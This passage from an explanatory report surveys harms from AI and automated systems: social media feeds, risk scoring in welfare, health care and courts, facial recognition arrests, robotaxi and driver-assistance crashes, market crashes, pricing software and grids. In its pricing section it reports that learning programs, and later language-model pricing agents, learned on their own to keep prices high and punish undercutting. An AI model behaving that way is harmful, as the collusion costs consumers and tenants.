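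People may also disagree about whether a shift in opinion counts as harm, since those who share the new opinions may welcome it. The more general worry is that a company could, perhaps unintentionally, shift the views of millions of people by a few percentage points without their noticing. These users didn't change party, but a shift of a few points on immigration or a war could still matter in a close election.

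Reordering a feed can also change polarisation if someone does it for that purpose, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge. In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange X's ranked feed for 1,256 people during the 2024 election campaign. It moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes down for some participants and up for others. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale among people who had these posts moved down, and cooled by about as much among those who had them moved up. The change was small, but the experiment was short, and the extension didn't change what people saw in their apps or which accounts they followed.

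### Teenagers' mental health

Public concern about feeds has centred on teenagers, but the evidence about them is harder to interpret. A 2023 review by a committee of the US National Academies found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the whole population, though it accepted that some young people could be harmed. Researchers at the University of Manchester later followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years and found no evidence that those who used social media more went on to have more symptoms of anxiety or depression.

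Experiments on adults have found small benefits from quitting social media. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. One standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between a person and the average. Changing the feed without leaving the app appears to do even less. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching ranking on or off had no significant effect on wellbeing.

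These results make it unlikely that feeds seriously harm a typical user, but the total harm across all users could still be large. None of these studies could detect a loss per user as small as System A's. Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. If social media pushed one teenager in a thousand into a serious depression, it would harm 100,000 out of every 100 million, but a study of 25,000 pupils would include only about 25 who were affected.

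Ranking is also only one part of what these studies covered. Time on social media includes bullying by classmates, messages from strangers and lost sleep, and some of these would remain if every feed were chronological.

### The cases in court

The court cases have a similar problem, partly for a legal reason. Section 230, a US law, shields internet companies from liability for what other people post. Lawyers for young users have therefore concentrated on features the companies built themselves, such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so the user never reaches the end. The designs at issue include ranking, but also late-night notifications, visible like counts and filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. The states that sued Meta also accused it of misleading the public and collecting data from children under 13.

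The first of the individual lawsuits to reach a verdict ended in Los Angeles in March 2026. The jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harm to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta appealed in July, arguing that nobody can link teenage mental health to a single app. About a week later, ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that YouTube had also appealed.

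A day before that verdict, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta broke state law thousands of times and set a penalty of $375 million. The state argued that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harms to young people, and also ordered it to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Meta disputes the verdict and says it will appeal.

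In the largest case, a joint one, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August, and eight days later Meta settled with them and nearly all the other states. Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories signed an agreement worth up to $17.1 billion, and Texas announced its own for more than $1 billion, which is why some news reports value the deal at $17 billion and others at $18 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Only $12 billion of the $17.1 billion is certain. Meta will owe the remaining $5 billion or so if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent rules and make comparable payments, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). New Mexico stayed out because it had already won in court, and Florida because its attorney general thought the terms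 too weak.

Under the main agreement, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. If the rival platforms agree to similar terms, the limit would drop to one hour and the block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta must also offer teenagers a feed without personalised ranking, as the EU's Digital Services Act already requires of large platforms. Most of the obligations last ten years. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved the deal the day it was announced.

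Most of these terms limit how long teenagers spend in the apps and leave the ranked feed as the default. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement does not address infinite scroll. An expert interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) expects that a determined teenager could get around the limits.

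Even a payment of this size doesn't prove that Meta's products caused the harm. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and companies can have good reasons to settle claims they believe are false. If a company thought it had a 90% chance of winning at trial but would have to pay $200 billion if it lost, its expected loss would be $20 billion, so settling for $17 billion would cost less. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor quoted in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial* (Bansal, 2026), thinks companies are settling even cases they might win. He says a plaintiff will find it hard to show that one specific feature harmed her, but that this is a subtle point to explain to a jury that dislikes the defendant.

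The Los Angeles verdict is better evidence, because jurors heard both sides over five weeks. But they were judging the effect on one person, with her own history and difficulties, and they could be right about her even if the average user was not harmed.

More verdicts would help. Over 3,000 similar cases are pending together in California's courts and over 3,000 more in federal court, and the judges picked a few as test cases to show what the rest might be worth. But most of the test cases have ended before a jury could decide them. Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok settled the first federal test case brought by a school district in May, and the next was due in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026). TikTok agreed in September to pay Alabama at least $100 million. By early November all four companies had settled, on confidential terms, with two teenagers whose joint trial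 was about to begin in Los Angeles. Eric Goldman, another law professor, told Bansal that the test cases were meant to work as a statistical sample, and that each settlement removes a data point.

Meta's agreement with the states could eventually produce better evidence than the trials have. An independent auditor will have access to the company's raw data, internal documents and staff, and can check whether the new limits reduce harm. The public will get summaries of the findings, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social media, expects that the states will have to keep the full reports confidential.

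## What goes wrong when AI scores and identifies people?

If feeds do harm most of their users, the harm to each is probably small. Scoring systems are used to assess fewer people, but one wrong score can lose somebody a benefit or a job, or put them in jail for months.

### How an institution gets a score

An institution usually builds a scoring system from its own records. A city that wants to catch welfare fraud, for instance, collects records of past investigations, including what officials knew about each person and whether they found a violation. Engineers choose what the model will predict, in this case whether officials found a violation, as a stand-in for actual fraud. The model then gives every current recipient a score, the city sets a cut-off, and an official or another program acts on the people who score above it.

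Rotterdam ran a system like this from 2017 to 2021. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, the city's model turned 315 inputs into a score between 0 and 1. The inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective impressions. Officials used the scores to rank every recipient in the city, and in an average year they investigated roughly the 1,000 ranked riskiest.

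Any of these steps can go wrong. The records cover only people whom someone chose to investigate, so they reflect investigators' past suspicions. The cut-off determines how many innocent people officials will check, and the harm to those people depends on what officials do next. A request for a payslip is a nuisance, but if payments stop on the day the letter arrives, a family may not be able to pay its rent.

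### Predicting the wrong thing

The Optum program that used cost as a measure of need is the best-documented case of a badly chosen target. Hospitals used it to choose which patients with complicated illnesses would get extra nurses and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the program's scores with the medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large hospital.

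The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But treating Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than treating White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because poorer patients find it harder to get treatment. Accurate cost predictions therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were.

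Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect with a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real program could not do that well, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. The top-scoring group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. The program's maker confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients and helped find a prediction target that removed most of it, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

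### Two definitions of fairness

Changing what a score predicts does not settle what would make it fair. American courts use a program called COMPAS to score defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to offend again. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years, counting a score of 5 or more as higher risk.

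| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica called the program biased because of the last two rows. A Black defendant who stayed out of trouble was almost twice as likely as a White one to have received a bad score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, pointed to the second row and replied that a bad score meant much the same for Black and White defendants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right.

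The conflict follows arithmetically from different rates of reoffending. For example, 500 people might reoffend in one group of 1,000 defendants and 400 in another. A program flags 80% of the future reoffenders in each group, and two thirds of the people it flags do reoffend, so flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups. In the first group, it flags 400 future reoffenders and 200 other people, who are 40% of the 500 who would not reoffend. In the second, it flags 320 future reoffenders and 160 other people, who are only 27% of the 600 who would not reoffend.

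Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put this in one equation:

false positive rate = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − v) / v) × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders the program misses. If v and m are equal across two groups but p is not, the false positive rates have to differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Their three conditions were that a 30% score, for example, means a 30% chance of reoffending in both groups, that the average score for reoffenders is the same in both groups, and that the average score for non-reoffenders is too. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. The proof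 also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

Someone therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. A judge may want a score to mean the same thing for everyone, while ProPublica focused on defendants wrongly classed as future criminals. A court could equalize the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but it would then treat people with the same risk differently. Critics add that such corrections make the public somewhat less safe. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that this effect is exaggerated.

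The gap between 51% and 39% is open to doubt. "Reoffended" here means that police arrested the person again, so if they arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap comes from policing, and a perfectly calibrated score would reproduce it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found a mistake in ProPublica's data that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. The mistake barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

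A score that is fair to groups can still be arbitrary for one person, because engineers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but score that person differently. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studies this problem in RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, and proposes a "lowest-risk policy" that resolves such differences in the prisoner's favour.

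### Accusations in bulk

The Dutch tax authority began using a self-learning model in 2013 to score applications for childcare benefit. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that foreigners got higher risk scores. Officials suspended the benefits of parents the model selected and investigated them, but could not see why it had given anyone a high score. Their unit also had to recover enough money to cover its own costs. The authority could demand years of benefits back over a missing signature, and some demands reached six figures, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*.

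A study by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as others to face checks (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). Families lost their homes, and some parents lost custody of their children. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021.

The number of victims is uncertain. The state has compensated 44,000 people, but in June 2026 NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relayed a newspaper investigation's finding that at least 20,000 of them were not victims. At €30,000 or more each, that would be at least €600 million paid in error. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny it. The model did not pick out every real victim, and its scores would have done far less damage if the law had allowed for small mistakes. Amnesty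 International itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, used no machine learning. It averaged each person's yearly income over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while on benefits. The government then demanded the benefits back. The judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The head of the later royal commission called the averaging "patently unreliable" in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

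In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion. It also reports that the judge thanked two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving Robodebt notices. Services Australia expects the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

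An even larger Australian error has attracted much less notice. Officials used another unlawful method to calculate A$4.31 billion in welfare debts, affecting almost three million people, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025). Some of them did owe money, and the department has to recalculate each debt. But the case makes it hard to blame AI in particular for mass false accusations, because a large agency can make them with simple arithmetic if it puts the burden of proof on people who can't easily answer.

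### Looking for rare people

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists in a database. Police use it live to compare passers-by with a watchlist, or after a crime to try to identify a suspect recorded on camera.

Suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 people, of whom 10 are wanted. The software recognises 90% of wanted people and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of everyone else. It will find 9 of the 10, but it will also flag about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than one alert in a hundred will be correct. Although the software is rarely wrong about any one person, it scans so many innocent people that false alarms far outnumber true matches.

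Real systems can do much better than this. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live cameras scanned about 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and raised just over 2,000 alerts, of which 10 were false. It kept false alerts low partly by setting a strict threshold for a match, which must cause the system to miss some wanted people. Encouraged by such figures, the British government announced plans in January 2026 to increase the number of vans with live cameras from 10 to 50.

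Predictions of violence are harder to improve. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes that only 2–5% of defendants awaiting trial are typically arrested again for violence. If 30 of every 1,000 defendants will be rearrested for violence, a program that flags 60% of them and 20% of the other defendants flags 18 people correctly and 194 wrongly. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it doesn't change how defendants rank against each other. At rearrest rates this low, COMPAS's "high-risk" flags for violence would be wrong more often than right.

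Most of the known wrongful arrests from face recognition in the United States have come from police searching a database of faces after a crime. The larger the database, the more likely it is to contain a stranger who looks like the suspect, and the software will return that stranger as a possible match even if the culprit isn't there. If a witness then picks the same person from a line-up, that adds little evidence, because the software selected that person for looking like the suspect.

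Most police forces know this and tell officers to treat a match only as a lead. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes what happens when officers treat it as grounds for arrest. A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after police in North Dakota allegedly treated a match this way (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). In Kentucky, a detective arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case after Vizcay Osorio showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead and ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion. The detective cannot claim immunity at this stage (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

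CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in recent years. That is very few compared with the millions of arrests US police make each year, but the true figure must be higher. Police do not always tell defendants that software identified them, and someone who pleads guilty to avoid a trial will not appear in any count.

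### Employers and insurers

American courts are also working out who is responsible for scores in hiring and insurance. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from the company Workday, and all of them turned him down. He sued Workday for discrimination. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed him to seek out other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. That group could be very large. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period the case covers. The judge has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

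A few months earlier, a federal judge in Minnesota had let part of a case against the insurer UnitedHealth proceed. Patients and their families say the company used a program called nH Predict to cut short nursing care that doctors thought necessary. UnitedHealth says the program does not decide coverage. The plaintiffs allege an error rate of 90%, based on how often patients won their appeals. But very few patients appealed, and those who did probably had the strongest cases, so the true error rate could be far lower.

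### Are people any better?

Defenders of scoring reply that officials, doctors and judges are biased too, and there is good evidence for this. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three other researchers used records of bail decisions in New York City to estimate what a model would have done. The model could have cut crime by released defendants by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. In the health program, doctors could overrule the scores but did little to correct them. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

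But those New York gains came from a simulation in which the model's scores determined each decision, and real judges can ignore a score. Kentucky made risk scores compulsory in bail decisions in 2011, and the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges released slightly more defendants at first but gradually returned to their old habits.

The better argument for scores is that outsiders can audit them if they have access to the program. Researchers can run it on thousands of old cases, change one input and see how the result changes, which nobody can do with a judge. Obermeyer and colleagues, who had unusual access, found the fault in the health program this way, and its maker could correct it for every hospital at once. Companies normally keep such programs secret, and the Dutch tax authority hid its model from parents, journalists and members of parliament for years.

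An audit may also show that there is no good fix. Amsterdam tested a welfare-fraud model for bias and adjusted it, but a live trial revealed new biases against different groups, and the city dropped the project in 2023. The audit stopped a bad system early, whereas Rotterdam and the tax authority discovered the problems with theirs only after using them on real people for years.

### How large is the harm?

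The harm is severe for those it reaches, and it falls mostly on people who are poor, ill, foreign or already known to the police. Measured in healthy years of life lost, the totals are much smaller than those for feeds. If each of Robodebt's 433,000 targets lost a month of healthy life to debt and worry, which is only a guess, they lost about 36,000 healthy years in total, or 9,000 for each year the scheme ran. System A, the hypothetical feed, caused a loss of 100,000 a year. But this measure leaves out much of the harm, including the injustice of a state wrongly accusing people of fraud.

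Scoring systems seem very unlikely to cause a sudden global catastrophe, because they are separate from one another and courts can reverse many of their decisions, even if it takes ten years. This reasoning doesn't apply to military systems that score people as targets, because an air strike can't be reversed on appeal.

Mass surveillance is the main reason to worry about larger harm. A police platform in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, combined data from cameras, phones and checkpoints. According to a leaked bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to camps. Much of the platform appears to have run on simple rules, as Robodebt did, but facial recognition cameras let the police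 apply such rules to people who have done nothing to attract attention.

False alarms do not restrain a government like this. It can detain all 1,009 people in the facial recognition example to catch 9 of those it wanted. Better accuracy would spare many innocent people but would also make it easier to find every organiser of a protest. For this reason, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes police use of the technology even if it is fully accurate, as Guariglia (2025) explains in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*.

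Some evidence suggests that surveillance helps repressive governments stay in power. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after protests, and that the purchases made later protests less likely. This is far from proof that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Repressive governments lasted for decades with paper files and informers, and some fell despite them. But informers cost money and can change sides, and replacing them with software would remove one way such governments have ended.

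## How risky are systems that run vehicles, markets and infrastructure?

Control systems can cause harm directly because their output goes straight to a brake, a valve or a stock exchange. A score, by contrast, harms someone only when an official or another program acts on it.

### The control loop

A control system measures something, compares the measurement with a goal, acts to reduce the difference, and then measures again. A thermostat does this with temperature. In the simplest programmed version, the action equals the error, e, multiplied by a fixed number, K. If each unit of action changes the temperature by an amount a, the error after one round is

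new e = (1 − a × K) × e

If a thermostat corrects half the temperature error each round, the error halves every round. If it corrects by 2.5 times the error, the room overshoots and the error grows by half each round. A badly set controller can therefore do harm without any intelligence, but an engineer can calculate the bad settings by hand before anyone switches it on.

A learned controller replaces the formula with a trained model, for example one that turns camera images into steering. Engineers train it on recordings of human drivers, or let it practise in a simulator and reward good results. It can handle scenes that nobody could write rules for, such as a cyclist wobbling around a parked van. But nobody can work out from the model's numbers how it will respond to a new scene, so its makers rely heavily on tests.

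These systems don't have to be clever to do great damage. A sale by one trading program can lower a price that other programs react to, spreading trouble in thousandths of a second. Copies of the same software also share the same faults. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day, for an average of one breakdown a day. If the faults are independent, the breakdowns are spread out and a tow truck can deal with them. If the fault lies in shared software, nothing may happen for three years, and then all 1,000 taxis stop in the same minute.

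### Driverless taxis

Waymo, Google's sister company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It has published crash figures for the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026, alongside rates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
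| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row means about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo designed the comparison, though, and had to make several judgement calls. People don't report roughly a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to compensate. It didn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. The human figures leave out freeways, none of the cities gets much snow, and the mileage data can't be corrected for time of day. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars, so they are a fair guide to what happens when robotaxis replace average traffic, but they don't show whether a robotaxi is safer than a sober person in a new car.

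Waymo's cars haven't yet driven far enough for the figures to show much about deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison using only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The advantage was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the cars did 4% worse on a small sample. The overall figure is based on 64 crashes, but Waymo's own comparison also favored its cars.

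Researchers can't repeat this for Waymo's rivals, which don't publish their driverless mileage. Espeland (2026), of the US road safety regulator NHTSA, counted 1,493 crashes with automated driving engaged between July 2021 and June 2025, but without the mileage, nobody can tell whether that number is high for the distance driven.

Robotaxis have also failed together. On 31 March 2026, over a hundred cars run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at once in Wuhan, some on overpasses, trapping passengers for up to two hours. China then suspended new permits for driverless cars (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars, so about a tenth of it stopped.

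San Francisco had a similar episode in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out its traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday but sent so many requests at once that they created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer blocked streets and emergency vehicles. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called this a failure of management rather than software, since Waymo could have suspended the service earlier. Stopping makes sense for a single car that can't resolve a situation, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped cars could block the way during an earthquake or a fire.

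Shared software also makes repairs quick. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and slowed down, but still drove into it. All 3,791 of the company's driverless systems had the same flaw, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and on the same day Waymo restricted where and when all of them could drive.

### Cars that need a driver

Far more people use driver assistance than robotaxis, and its record is worse. It steers and brakes but requires a person to watch the road. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been on. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit something in its path, and those crashes killed 14 people. Investigators could determine when the hazard became visible in 109 cases, and in 59 of those an attentive driver would have seen it at least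 five seconds before impact. Most drivers braked in the last second or not at all.

NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers, and described a "critical safety gap" between what people expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Watching a machine that is nearly always right is dull, so people stop paying attention. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the same complacency among the professionals who supervise self-driving test cars.

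Driver assistance might still save lives overall, but IIHS (2024) found little evidence that it prevents crashes and compared it to conveniences like power windows. Tesla executives have said that a car using Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's more advanced system, is ten times safer than one with a human driver. In a letter to the regulator, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) objected that Tesla had compared its own crashes in which airbags deployed with a national count of crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are milder. Tesla also counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, while the regulator uses a 30-second window.

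Official figures can't resolve the dispute, because NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report miles driven. The regulator is still investigating how FSD performs in glare and other poor visibility, after nine crashes and one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden others. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reports further deaths, based on federal filings that Tesla had partly redacted.

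### The Boeing 737 MAX

The deadliest recent failure of a control system involved no machine learning. Boeing added a program called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the plane's large engines tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. When a vane on the fuselage showed that the plane was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the tail surface to bring the nose down. If the pilots corrected this, the program waited five seconds and, if the reading was still too high, tilted the tail surface again.

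The plane had two vanes, but MCAS read only one of them at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that vane gave a false reading. The pilots countered the program more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157 more.

MCAS did what its designers had specified. They had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds, but Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. After the first crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that the fleet could have up to 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

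### Two accidents in the markets

US share prices were already down about 4% on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. News reports identified the investor as the fund company Waddell & Reed. The investor's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The sale took 20 minutes, but according to Posner in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, a sale of this size, worth $4.1 billion, would normally take five hours.

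High-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a position for only seconds, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them among themselves, which raised the trading volume. The designers of the investor's program had treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, so the program sold faster even though few real buyers remained. Futures fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other programs bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many firms' systems then stopped trading, and a few shares sold for a cent.

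At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and prices recovered most of their losses within half an hour. Euromoney's *Hot potato may be a red herring* quotes some traders who dispute that the big sale caused the crash. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing fake orders.

Knight Capital's accident two years later began when a technician forgot to install new software on one of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to stock exchanges. That server still held an old program, unused for years, which started running because the new software reused its switch. The old program was supposed to send out small orders until they added up to a customer's full order, but engineers had since moved the code that kept count, so it did not stop when it reached that total.

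On 1 August 2012, Knight's trading system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in the first 45 minutes after the market opened. Staff guessed that the new software was to blame and removed it from the seven servers that were working, which made those fail too. Knight lost about $460 million and agreed that year to a takeover by a rival.

Neither accident required machine learning. Machine learning could add a further problem if many firms buy the same few trading models, because the firms might then all sell at once. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 governments, listed this among its concerns about AI.

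### Software that sets prices

Pricing programs run the same loop much more slowly and can do harm while working perfectly. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists published simulations of two competing sellers, each run by a simple learning program. The program kept an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given both sellers' last prices. After each round, it adjusted the estimate for the price it had just charged:

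new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to charge high prices, and typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over ordinary competition. They had also, in effect, learned to punish undercutting. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both prices then gradually rose again.

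This took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a very simple market, or over a thousand years at one price change a day. But companies can train such programs in simulation first. Later experiments by Sara Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents built on language models reached high prices much faster, again without being told to collude. There is some evidence from real markets too. A study of German petrol stations found that in places with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software.

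RealPage sells software that recommends rents. The US Justice Department alleged in 2024 that landlords gave the software private data about their leases and got back recommendations based on their competitors' data. White House economists estimated that this cost tenants $3.8 billion in 2023, or about $70 a month for each flat priced this way. RealPage disputed such claims. In November 2025 it agreed to a proposed settlement that would bar it from using competing landlords' private data to set current rents and from training its models on such data less than a year old. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. By then, more than two dozen landlords had agreed to pay tenants over $141 million in a separate lawsuit.

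### Power, water and data centres

AI controls less physical infrastructure than people might expect. Grid operators use machine learning mainly to forecast demand and wind and solar output, while the relays that disconnect a faulty line still follow fixed rules. Some software charges and discharges large batteries automatically as prices change. Water companies use learned models to look for leaks and plan pumping. AI has more control in data centres, and since 2018 Google has let a learned controller run the cooling in some of its own.

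Power grids can fail in cascades without any AI. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, and operators did not notice that power lines were failing. The current moved to other lines and overloaded them. Protective relays disconnected those lines as intended, but this overloaded still more lines and spread the blackout to about 50 million people in the US and Canada. European investigators described a similar chain in the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, where rising voltage made power plants disconnect, and their disconnection raised the voltage further.

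Data centres have added a new way for this to happen. In July 2024 a power line fault in northern Virginia caused several brief voltage dips. Equipment at about 60 data centres responded in the same way, switching them to backup power almost simultaneously, and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand. Operators kept the power on, but NERC, the North American grid reliability body, warned that such losses could become larger as data centres grow. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners also advised infrastructure operators against letting language models make safety decisions.

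### How far does old safety engineering help?

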